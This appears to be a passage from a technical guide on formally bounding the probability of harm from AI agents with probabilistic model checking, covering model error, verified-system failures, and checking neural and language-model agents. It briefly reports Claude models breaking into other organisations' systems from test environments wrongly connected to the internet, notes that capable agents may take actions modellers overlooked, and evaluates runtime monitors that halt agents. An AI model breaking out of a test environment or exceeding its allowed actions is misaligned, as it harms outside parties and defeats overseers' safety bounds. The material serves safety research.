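A parametric model replaces unknown probabilities with symbols, and the result is a formula instead of a number. Let $a$ be the probability that deploying at once leads to "faulty", and $b$ the probability that pressing on leads to "harm". The four policies then have these risks:

| Policy | Probability of harm | At $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ | At $a=0.2$, $b=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
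| at once, press on | $ab$ | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| at once, roll back | $0.1a/(1-0.9a)$ | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| in stages, press on | $b/26$ | 0.0077 | 0.0115 |
| in stages, roll back | $1/251$ | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |

Pmax is the largest of the four. A team can also use the formulas to see which measurements it needs. If $b$ is at most 0.3, then proving that $a$ is at most 0.1 lowers Pmax to 0.03, and blocking the option to press on would lower it further, to 0.024, without any new data.

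Such formulas quickly become too large to use. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for the probability of winning is already very large for a simplified Orchard game with 90 states. Storm can avoid computing the formula, for example by dividing the possible parameter values into regions where a requirement holds and regions where it fails.

Parameters also record that several transitions depend on the same unknown. Suppose harm occurs only if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and then tails. If the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of harm is at most $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. An interval MDP lets each toss have its own bias, so its bound is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The limits for Orchard may also be too wide, because they allow the die to have a different bias in each state of the game.

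Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use these shared unknowns to get narrower ranges from the same data. In one example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known mixture of the two channels' reliabilities. Their method first computes an ordinary range for each mixture, then narrows the ranges using only the pairs of reliabilities that fit all of them at once.

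They compared the methods on 100,000 simulated runs with 99.9% confidence. For the largest rover model, with 1.7 million states, plain ranges bounded the probability that the best policy meets its requirement between 0 and 0.877. The new method narrowed this to between 0.599 and 0.635 in about the same computing time. It still treats the ranges as independent in the final calculation, because accounting exactly for all the connections between them is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

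Sometimes no parameter values fit all the ranges. If the assumed structure is correct, this happens with probability at most 0.1% at the confidence level used, so it is strong evidence that the model is wrong. Plain ranges have no such check. But a wrong structure can still fit the data, and the narrower result may then be false.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) presents a method that needs fewer samples because it uses a different kind of structure, in which parts of the state change independently. Ten independent copies of the deployment model have about a million joint states, but a learner that uses this independence needs to sample only forty actions, four per copy. The method also lets a team compute a valid bound from any number of samples. A power cut that affects all ten copies would violate the independence assumption.

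### Simulating whole runs

Statistical model checking simulates many complete runs of a model and counts how many reach harm, instead of solving the equations. Estimating the probability of harm to within 0.01 takes the same 18,445 or 9,701 samples as before, whether the model has four states or $10^{12}$. The simulator doesn't have to store the states, so it can be used on models too large to check exhaustively. But the result has only a confidence level, even when every probability in the model is exact, because another set of runs would give a different estimate.

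The simplest form also covers just one policy, because a simulator has to choose an action whenever several are available. Budde and colleagues, for instance, turned MDPs into Markov chains for their experiments by choosing among the available actions with equal probability. In the deployment example, this would estimate 9/733, the probability for an agent that acts at random, rather than the worst case of 0.02. Sampling many policies helps only if dangerous ones are common enough to appear in the sample.

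Simulation can also give a wrong estimate when runs have no time limit. If a simulator stops each run after 10,000 steps and counts unfinished runs as safe, it will report harm in about 0.1% of runs from the state with two rare exits, although the true probability is 50%. Counting unfinished runs as harmful gives a valid upper bound, but here that bound would be nearly 100%.

Average damage is harder to estimate than the probability of harm, because one rare disaster can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues simulated a chain with a rare, very large reward and computed the textbook 95% confidence interval from 500 runs. The interval contained the true average about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs missed the rare event. If the damage in a single run has no known limit, no statistical method can guarantee an upper bound on the average from samples alone.

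### What the confidence level covers

A bound on a learned model combines a theorem with a statistical claim. In the deployment example, the theorem is that if $a$ is at most 0.20, $b$ is at most 0.3 and the rest of the model is right, then harm has probability at most 0.06 under every policy. A verified checker can confirm this. The statistical claim is that $a$ and $b$ lie in those ranges, which no checker can confirm from the model. If the ranges were estimated from data with a joint confidence of 95%, the bound of 0.06 also has a confidence of 95%.

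The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, at most 5% of the repetitions would produce a range that excludes the true value. It is not the probability that this particular bound is true. Bayesian methods do give such a probability, but they need prior weights for the possible models. If a range is wrong, the theorem guarantees no limit on the harm.

The confidence level therefore has to match the size of the bound. Suppose a company deploys a system only if the proved bound is at most $10^{-6}$, with 95% confidence. The chance that it deploys a system which then causes harm is guaranteed only to be at most $0.05 + 10^{-6}$, and nearly all of that limit comes from the 95% confidence level. Lowering the $0.05$ to $10^{-6}$ as well would require about 13.8 million trials without a failure, instead of 3 million. That is less than five times as many, so there is little reason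 to keep the customary 95% when the claim concerns very rare harm.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment. Three million trials could consist of 30 test scenarios repeated 100,000 times each. If no trial failed, the team would have strong evidence that the system is reliable in those 30 scenarios. But even if the team drew them at random from the scenarios the system will meet, the system could still fail every time in up to 9.5% of deployment scenarios, at 95% confidence. If the team chose the 30 because they were easy to set up, the data put no upper limit on the failure rate in other scenarios.

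## What a proved bound says about the real world

A model checker proves statements about a model. Applying one of them to a real system takes further premises, so the full claim is a conditional. For the deployment example it runs as follows. If

1. the system starts in the model's initial state, and the model contains every situation that can arise and every possible move between them,
2. the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action,
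3. the model's probabilities are correct,
4. the agent can take only the actions in the model,
5. the label "harm" covers every outcome that people would count as harm, and
6. the query covers the whole period that people care about,

then harm has probability at most 0.02, whatever the agent does.

A certificate checker confirms only that 0.02 is a correct bound for the model. If a premise is false, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on harm in the real system.

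### Six ways for a bound to fail

Omitting even a rare transition from the model matters when the bound is small. Suppose staged deployment destroys customer data outright once in a thousand attempts, and the model lacks this transition. The careful agent's true risk is then 3/502, or about 0.006, which is 50% higher than the 1/251 in the model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline test environments to the internet, and Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In a model of those tests with no transition from the test environment to the internet, such break-ins would have had probability 0.

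The second premise, the Markov property, can fail even when every measured frequency is right. In the model, a change that has just failed is no more likely to fail again than a new one. Suppose that one change in ten is broken and always fails when the agent deploys it at once, while the other nine always work. A team that tests new changes will correctly measure a failure rate of 0.1. But an agent that deploys at once, rolls back and tries again will keep repeating the cycle with a broken change until a rollback causes harm. Its risk of causing harm is therefore 0.1, about nine times the 1/91 in the model and five times the bound for every policy. The modeller could fix the model by adding a variable that records whether the change is broken, but would first have to realise that the variable is needed.

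The third premise includes the estimation error discussed above, which a confidence level covers only if the tests resemble deployment.

The premise about actions is especially likely to fail for a capable agent. If a model of a disk leaves out a type of failure, the omission matters only as often as that failure happens by chance. But an agent that searches for ways to finish its job may find an action the modeller overlooked, and may then take it every time.

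People decide what the label "harm" covers. If a deployment publishes customer data instead of losing it, the run ends in "done" and counts as a success.

The last premise fails when someone applies a bound proved for one change to a year of changes, or when damage begins within the time limit but doesn't reach a harm state until after it.

### How model error adds up

Failures of the first four premises all change the chances of what happens next, so a single number can measure them. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose that, after every history and every action, the real distribution of the next state is within $e$ of the model's. Let $p$ be the proved bound on harm within $n$ steps. The real probability of harm then has a limit too:

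1. Imagine the model and the real system running side by side, from the same state and under the same policy. Two distributions within $e$ of each other have at least $1-e$ of their probability in common. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states together so that they are equal with probability at least $1-e$, while each still follows its own distribution.
2. As long as the two runs are equal, the agent has the same history in both and chooses in the same way, so step 1 applies again. The runs stay equal for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^n$.
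3. The real run can reach harm only if the model's run does too, or if the two have separated. The first has probability at most $p$, and the second at most $1-(1-e)^n$.

Hence

$$P(\text{real harm within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; p + 1 - (1-e)^n.$$

For a proved bound of $p = 10^{-6}$, the limits are:

| Error per step, $e$ | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
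| $10^{-8}$ | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.00000101 | 0.000002 |

With an error of one in ten thousand per step, the proved bound of $10^{-6}$ is irrelevant. Improving it to $10^{-9}$ would not visibly change the first row.

The formula counts every departure from the model as ending in harm, which is usually too pessimistic. If deploying at once really fails with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, then $e$ is 0.05, and the formula for two steps gives $0.02 + 1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.12$. The real worst case is $0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.03$. But no smaller limit holds in general, because if a model has no path to harm and the real system goes to harm with probability $e$ at every step, the probability of harm within $n$ steps is exactly $1-(1-e)^n$.

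How one measures the error also matters. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (2017) proves a tight bound on how much the behaviour of two nearly matching models can differ. It also notes that under a different definition of "nearly matching", the error in a reachability probability can reach 1 in two steps, however small the allowed mismatch. Comparing transition probabilities one at a time has this effect. Suppose a model gives 10,000 safe states a probability of 0.0001 each, and gives 0 to another 10,000 states that lead straight to harm. If the real system does the reverse, each probability is off by only 0.0001, but harm is certain instead of impossible. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, so it captures this difference.

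Dalrymple and colleagues give a related rule in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This agrees with the formula above for $p = 0$. If the specification allows some probability of harm, that has to be added to the probability of failure. Their $\varepsilon$ is a probability of error, not a distance, and it must bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise, each of 10,000 steps could have an error probability of $10^{-4}$ while every run contained exactly one error. The rule would then give a lower bound of about 37% on the probability of an error-free run, although the true probability would be zero.

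Nobody can find $e$ by inspecting the model alone, because $e$ measures the difference between the model and the real system. The same PRISM file could describe one company's deployment system perfectly and another's very badly, and the model checker would return 0.02 for both. Only observing the real system, or knowing how it works, can put an upper bound on $e$. Observation alone would take a very large number of trials, as it does for any rare event. To keep the total error over 10,000 steps near $10^{-6}$, $e$ has to be about $10^{-10}$. Showing with 95% confidence that an action leads outside the model no more often than that would take about 30 billion trials in which it never does.

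A modeller can lower $e$ by using ranges or free choices in the model instead of exact numbers, because $e$ then only has to cover the distance from the real system to the nearest behaviour the model allows. This raises $p$, but it is often worthwhile because the model checker can compute the increase exactly, while the size of an unnoticed $e$ is unknown.

### A worst case for two Bluetooth devices

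A study of Bluetooth shows both how thorough a proof can be and how many premises it rests on. Before two Bluetooth devices can communicate, one has to discover the other. The searching device broadcasts on 32 radio frequencies in a changing order. The other listens on one frequency for about 11 milliseconds every 0.64 seconds and sleeps in between. After each reply, it waits a random time. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled this as a Markov chain in PRISM to study how long discovery can take.

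The devices' clocks can be in any position when the second device starts to listen, which gives 17,179,869,184 possible initial states. Duflot and colleagues checked them all. The first reply takes at most 2.5716 seconds, and 860,160 of the initial states lead to this worst case. For two replies, the expected time is at most 5.177 seconds, and 518 initial states reach that maximum. Simulating the protocol from random initial states would take about 100 million runs to have a 95% chance of trying at least one of those 518.

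If "harm" meant that no reply arrives within three seconds, model checking would therefore prove that the probability of harm in the model is zero from every initial state. In a busy office, this could easily be false. The model contains only one device waiting to be discovered, so replies from several devices cannot collide. It also leaves out radio interference and treats clock drift as negligible. Duflot and colleagues name additional devices and interference as future work. *Analysis of the Bluetooth device discovery protocol* reports simulations in which the presence of several devices affected the discovery time.

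A proved bound also depends on the simplified model behaving like the original. In one experiment, hand optimisations cut the number of states from 941 billion to 3.4 billion, mainly by replacing 2,012 steps of sleep with a single transition. Duflot and colleagues explain convincingly why this preserves the behaviour, but no program checked the equivalence because the original model was too large for the available bisimulation algorithms.

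Duflot and colleagues also used their exact results for one reply to estimate the delay probabilities for two, treating the two waiting times as independent. The estimate was slightly wrong because a device that sleeps before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second. For the longest delay, eight periods of sleep, the estimated probability was 0.00348 and the exact probability was 0.00371. This 6% error hardly matters for a phone, but a proved upper bound based on the independence assumption would have been false.

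### A second model of the same aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers modelled these encounters as an MDP, computed the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a table that the system uses. The advice is optimal under the model's assumptions about how aircraft move and how pilots respond.

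Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the advice with a different kind of model, one with continuous motion and no probabilities. They proved in which positions each piece of advice is safe under stated assumptions, then compared the result with the table in the then-current version of ACAS X. In some cases the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. Such conflicts give engineers particular encounters to investigate, which re-solving the original MDP can't do. They don't show which model is at fault, since the one without probabilities may rule out advice because of situations that are too unlikely to matter.

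### Where verified systems broke

The best evidence about which premises fail comes from ordinary software proofs, without probabilities. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof of correctness. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

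| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | a duplicated packet could make a request take effect twice |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. Comparable systems without proofs have many. The proofs worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs were in the assumptions behind them.

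Several of these bugs have counterparts in an MDP. The developers of one system, Chapar, had assumed a reliable network, but their program sent packets by a method that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old, and a lost one could keep an update from clients indefinitely. In an MDP, packet loss and duplication would be missing transitions. The bugs in the specifications resemble a "harm" label that leaves out some harmful states.

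Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but people who build such systems report much the same. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* estimates that programmers would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs without the formal specification of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping servers in agreement. It adds that the finished code is still only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

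Rushby (2009), drawing on long experience with formal proofs, ranks the dangers in a similar order in *Software Verification and System Assurance*: incorrect formalisation first, gaps in what the proof covers second, and errors in the proof tool a distant third. He sets aside wrong requirements, which he considers the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, because they undermine the whole safety argument and not just the proof. Certificates and verified checkers address only the third danger. The ranking somewhat understates their value here, because Rushby had theorem provers in mind, and probabilistic model checkers that use plain value iteration do return wrong answers, as the benchmarks showed. Once a user has switched to a sound method, though, further effort on the model will usually help more than the same effort on the solver.

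### Fetzer's argument

In the late 1980s there was a fierce dispute over whether a proof about a program can guarantee what a machine running it will do. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had written in 1969 that deduction alone, starting from a program's text, can in principle establish all the consequences of running it. *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), by the philosopher James Fetzer, rejects this view. It separates algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which act as causes inside a physical machine. Fetzer argues that deduction can settle facts about algorithms, but that what a physical machine will do is an empirical question. He therefore considers a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility".

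In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said it attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised such guarantees. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

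Other critics argued that the gap is real but small. In his review of the debate, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise quotes a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves very nearly like its mathematical counterpart. If that match were not good enough, they said, no mathematical model of reality could be useful and physical science would be impossible.

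Barwise accepted Fetzer's premise but not his pessimism. A theorem in applied mathematics is about a model, and it applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. Barwise called forgetting the difference between the model and the world the Fallacy of Identification. But engineers rely on such theorems all the time, and models of computers fit better than most. One reader, Richard Dudley, complained that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by leaving out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't resolve the ambiguity, since an "environment" can be either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

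Fetzer's claim is too strong on a trivial reading. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) notes that every program, on any hardware, provably meets a specification that is always true. The equivalent for harm is a probability bound of "at most 1", which needs no premises, though any bound below 1 does. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) answers Fetzer by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that runs. This removes the confusion between the two but does not close the gap between them.

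For bounds on harm, the most useful reply is a distinction that both Barwise and the AI pioneer John McCarthy drew between what a program does and what happens in the world as a result. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) describes a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification concerns its inputs and outputs, such as the rule that it must not clear an aircraft until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors and radios working, pilots obeying, and no aircraft flying outside the system. One can prove this only within a theory of how all these behave. Barwise thought such theories were much harder to get right than models of computers, because they have to include what users believe and want.

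A harm bound for an AI agent is nearly always of the second kind, because the model includes the agent's surroundings. The reply that logic gates match their mathematics is therefore little help. Fetzer's point is a technicality for a program on a well-made chip, but it becomes a practical problem when the theorem has premises about people, networks and institutions. The usual defence still applies, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue, every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

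### Reasons to prove bounds anyway

The list of premises is useful in itself. A team that only tests its system also assumes that the tests resemble deployment and that nothing important is missing, but it may never write these assumptions down. Fonseca and colleagues were able to concentrate on the few hundred lines where the verified code met the rest of the system, and they built tests for those parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Rushby recommends thorough testing of verified software because it probes the assumptions behind the proof.

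Modellers can also test a model with questions whose answers they already know. In the deployment example, Pmax should rise if a repair becomes riskier, and it should not be 0. A value of 0 most likely means that a label is misspelt or a guard is never true. Rushby reports that when researchers ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications that people had previously only read, they found flaws in most of them.

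A proof attempt can also find design errors, which are often worth fixing even if the model is imperfect. In the Bluetooth study, PRISM returned the initial states that lead to the 2.57-second wait, and Duflot and colleagues traced what happens from one of them. The searching device has just dropped the frequency on which the other device is listening. When the other device wakes up on a new frequency, the searching device is not broadcasting on that one either, and this continues for four sleep periods. The sequence follows from the protocol's published rules, so real devices that obey them can run into it whatever else the model omits.

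Comparisons between designs often need less accuracy than absolute bounds, because an error that affects both designs equally may not change their order. Duflot and colleagues compared two versions of the Bluetooth standard. In version 1.2, the second device sends its first reply without sleeping from about 50% of initial states, if all are equally likely. In version 1.1, which ignores the first message and replies to the second, the figure is 25%. But leaving the same thing out of both models can favour one design. Version 1.1 makes devices wait for a random time before replying so that their replies don't collide, but the model has only one replying device, so collisions can't occur. The advantage of version 1.2 could be smaller when many devices are replying.

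Finally, a team can use each premise to decide what to monitor once the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for world models to be monitored during operation. If the model gives each deployment a 0.1 chance of failure, 12 failures in the first 50 should cause alarm, because the probability of 12 or more under the model is only 0.3%. A single event with no counterpart in the model would refute the first premise.

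If the monitor can stop the system in time, it also improves the bound. Suppose it catches each departure from the model with probability at least $c$ and brings the system to a safe halt before any harm occurs. Real harm then requires either harm in the model or a departure that the monitor misses, so

$$P(\text{real harm within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; p + (1-c)\left(1-(1-e)^n\right).$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$, $e = 10^{-4}$ and 100 steps, a monitor that catches 99% of departures lowers the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001. The team can test the monitor by causing departures on purpose. Catching 299 in a row supports a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, provided the staged departures resemble real ones. A monitor does not help against a departure that causes harm in the same step, such as overwriting a database that has no backup.

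## Checking neural-network and language-model agents

A bound that covers every policy also covers a neural network. When that bound is too high to be useful, the user has to prove a tighter one for the particular agent. This is difficult because a trained network has no readable policy. Researchers have tried querying the agent for its action in each state, estimating a Markov chain from its recorded behaviour, and modelling the text it generates piece by piece. A shield avoids the problem by restricting what the agent can do.

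### Asking the agent in every state

COOL-MC, a tool from 2022, treats the agent as a fixed policy. The user writes an MDP of the agent's surroundings in PRISM's language. The tool starts in the initial state, gets the agent's action there and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each state it adds, until there are none left to add. This builds the induced Markov chain, in which Storm computes the probability of harm.

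In the deployment example, two questions to the agent are enough, one in "running" and one in "faulty". An agent that answers "in stages" to the first and "roll back" to the second has a risk of 1/251. The network's size and design don't matter, because the tool doesn't use the network's internals. The chain can be much smaller than the MDP, because it leaves out every state the agent never reaches.

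This approach fails when the state consists of continuous quantities, such as the angle and speed of a pole. An earlier method, MOSAIC, handles this case for small networks. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applied it to two standard control problems in which a network with three layers of 64 units keeps a pole upright. In their version, each action accidentally runs twice with probability 0.2. MOSAIC works with boxes, which are sets of states defined by a range for each quantity:

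1. For a given box and action, it computes guaranteed limits on the network's output over the whole box. These may show that the network always takes the action there, or never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC splits the box in half and tries again.
2. For each part of a box where the network always takes the same action, it computes further boxes that contain every state that could come next.
3. The boxes become the states of an MDP. Nobody knows where in a box the real system is, so the MDP's policy chooses the part.
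4. PRISM computes Pmax for reaching a failure state within the time limit.

Because Pmax is calculated for the least favourable part of each box, it is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every state in the starting box. The theorem covers the actual network and infinitely many starting states, provided the equations of motion are right. But the calculation is slow. For a horizon of only seven steps, when training runs could last 1,000, the MDPs had up to about 225,000 states and the two problems took roughly 50 and 30 minutes.

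### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended COOL-MC to language models. The tool turns each state into a prompt, sends it to the model and extracts an action from the reply. For example, one prompt contains a description of a 4 × 4 grid of ice, the positions of the holes and the agent, and an instruction to choose one of four directions. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time and otherwise slides sideways.

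The other two tasks were to drive a taxi without running out of fuel and to trade shares without going bankrupt. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models that could run on an ordinary computer. They compared these with policies from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn rewards. The table gives the probability of failure.

| Agent | Falls into water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
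|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

These models are far weaker than current ones, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts, so the table is weak evidence of what language models can do. Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they seem. Mistral's chain for the ice task has only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven, so the agent never reaches the goal. The chain's ten transitions are exactly those of an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row. In the taxi task, DeepSeek gave two invalid replies, which the tool replaced with a default action, so its zero may be partly due to that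 action.

The taxi results also didn't require a model checker, because one ordinary test run would have given the same answer. The language models' chains for this task have exactly as many transitions as states, so each state has a single successor and nothing is random.

Most of the computing time goes into generating replies. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the ice task.

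### Memory, sampling and wording

The probabilities in the table are exact, but they describe an agent few people would deploy, one that remembers nothing, always gives the same reply to the same prompt and sees only the prompts from the test.

A real agent's next action depends on the conversation so far, so a tool that ignores this history can miscalculate the probability of harm. The agent from the first section, which deploys at once, rolls back after the first failure and presses on after the second, has a probability of harm of 0.0118. A tool that queries the agent once about the state "faulty", with no history, gets the reply "roll back" and calculates 1/91, or 0.0110. Adding the history to the state would fix this, but if each step can have ten outcomes, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after twenty steps.

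Language models also normally choose their words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to make the replies repeatable. Suppose an agent deploys at once and, in "faulty", presses on 10% of the time. A single seeded reply will probably be "roll back", and a model built from that reply again gives 0.0110, while the true probability is about 0.0120. This problem is easier to solve, because a Markov chain can include the agent's randomness. The tool would need the probability of each action, which the software running the models did not provide. Repeating the prompt many times would give an estimate of that probability, with a confidence level.

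The wording of the agent's input is the hardest of these problems. The model has a single "faulty" state, but a real agent would see an error log, and the log would be different every time. Asking the agent once per state assumes that it would take the same action whichever log it saw. A modeller could instead let the policy choose any action that some log might trigger. But if every action has such a log, the result is the bound that holds for every policy, which the user was trying to improve on.

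### Learning a chain from recorded runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues don't ask the agent anything. Their system, ProbGuard, estimates a Markov chain from what the agent did in earlier runs and uses it to predict trouble in new ones. It works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. For a household robot these could be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for at least ten minutes". Each combination of answers is a state. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.
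2. The agent performs the task repeatedly while the program counts the transitions. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" lead to "stove on", which gives a probability of 0.17. The program then applies Laplace smoothing to the transitions that the expert considers possible.
3. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, with a query such as `P=? [G !"unsafe"]`, where `G` means "always". The program stores the answers in a table.
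4. While the agent works, a monitor looks up its current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning gives the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition.

Looking up a state takes less than 50 milliseconds when there are 32 states, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to reply.

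Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
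| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest monitor prevents nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mainly by keeping the agent from finishing its tasks. At least 87% of its runs ended with the task unfinished and nothing unsafe done. Warning the agent leads to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5.

If the learned chain is accurate, stopping the agent guarantees a limit on the share of runs that become unsafe. With a threshold of 0.9, a run can only begin in a state where the risk is at most 0.1, and stopping early can't increase that risk, so at most 10% of runs become unsafe. For thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the limits are 30%, 50% and 70%. The measured rates are all well below these limits. The guarantee doesn't cover warnings, because the chain describes an agent that never receives any. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, the unsafe rate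 was 14%, above the 10% limit for stopping.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Traffic laws often set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. To check these laws, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain's state to track the time left. It warned of every violation in the seven test scenarios in advance, in one case by 38.66 seconds.

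However, that warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised false alarms in 100% of the safe test cases. The false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and fell to zero only at 0.3, where the monitor stays silent until its estimated probability of a violation exceeds 70%. At that setting, the average warning before a collision was 12.57 seconds in one scenario and 0.34 seconds in another, which is hardly enough time to brake.

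### Why the learned chains certify nothing yet

ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs, but the bounds that Wang and colleagues use require between 185 and 1,016 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence on a single driving property. The stronger guarantee they sought for household tasks, which covers many properties at once, requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. This stronger guarantee is unattainable for driving because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, which makes the chain as sensitive to small errors as the state with two rare exits. Wang and colleagues say that they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying the chains.

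More runs would not help if the predicates were badly chosen. If the expert left out how long the robot has been away, the chain would give the same risk after one minute as after nine. The sample bounds cover errors in the transition probabilities but not errors in the choice of predicates, which Wang and colleagues name as a main threat to their results. Each chain also describes one agent on one kind of task, so if the developer replaces the language model, the old counts are not evidence about the new agent.

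*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a tool called TraceToChain. The paper treats each run as a path that ends in success or failure. The tool automatically groups similar steps into the states of a Markov chain, using features such as the type of tool call and whether there was an error. It then applies two tests before anyone uses the chain. The first compares predicted and observed times to success. The second checks whether the previous and current states together predict the next state better than the current state alone, which would mean the Markov property fails.

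The second test is essential because the timing test missed the problem in all 15 artificial data sets where the next step depended on the last two, while the second test caught it in all of them. On seven further sets of artificial runs, the predicted probability of success by a given step was within 0.053 of the frequency observed in runs that the tool had not used. All these runs were simulated, and the paper leaves the raw records of real agents on standard benchmarks to future work, so the study does not show how often real agents would pass the tests.

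The same paper suggests a check for hidden differences between tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its success rate is 0.5, so five independent attempts would all succeed with probability about 0.03. If all five attempts are at the same task, the probability is 0.5. A large gap between these numbers shows that the chain is missing something, such as task difficulty.

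AgentGuard, a 2025 system, also verifies agents while they run. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate AI agents, describes such monitors as necessary but reports that most provide only local safeguards that aren't connected to the system's requirements or its tests before release.

### Modelling the text itself

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. Text generation is therefore a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far. This solves the problems of memory and sampling, because the state contains the full history and the model supplies the transition probabilities.

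The number of states makes language models hard to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible continuations of five tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.8, or their number reaches a maximum, such as 15. It sends the remaining probability to a single final state. A separate program scores each text, for example for similarity to a copyrighted work, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a given score.

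Even with these limits, the chains grow quickly. For five tokens after the words "The player won because", the chain for Gemma-2B had about 17,000 states and the one for Mistral-7B had 260,351. Building and checking the Mistral chain took more than 13 hours. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one task. Even with only two plausible tokens at each step, there are about $10^{30}$ possible texts of 100 tokens.

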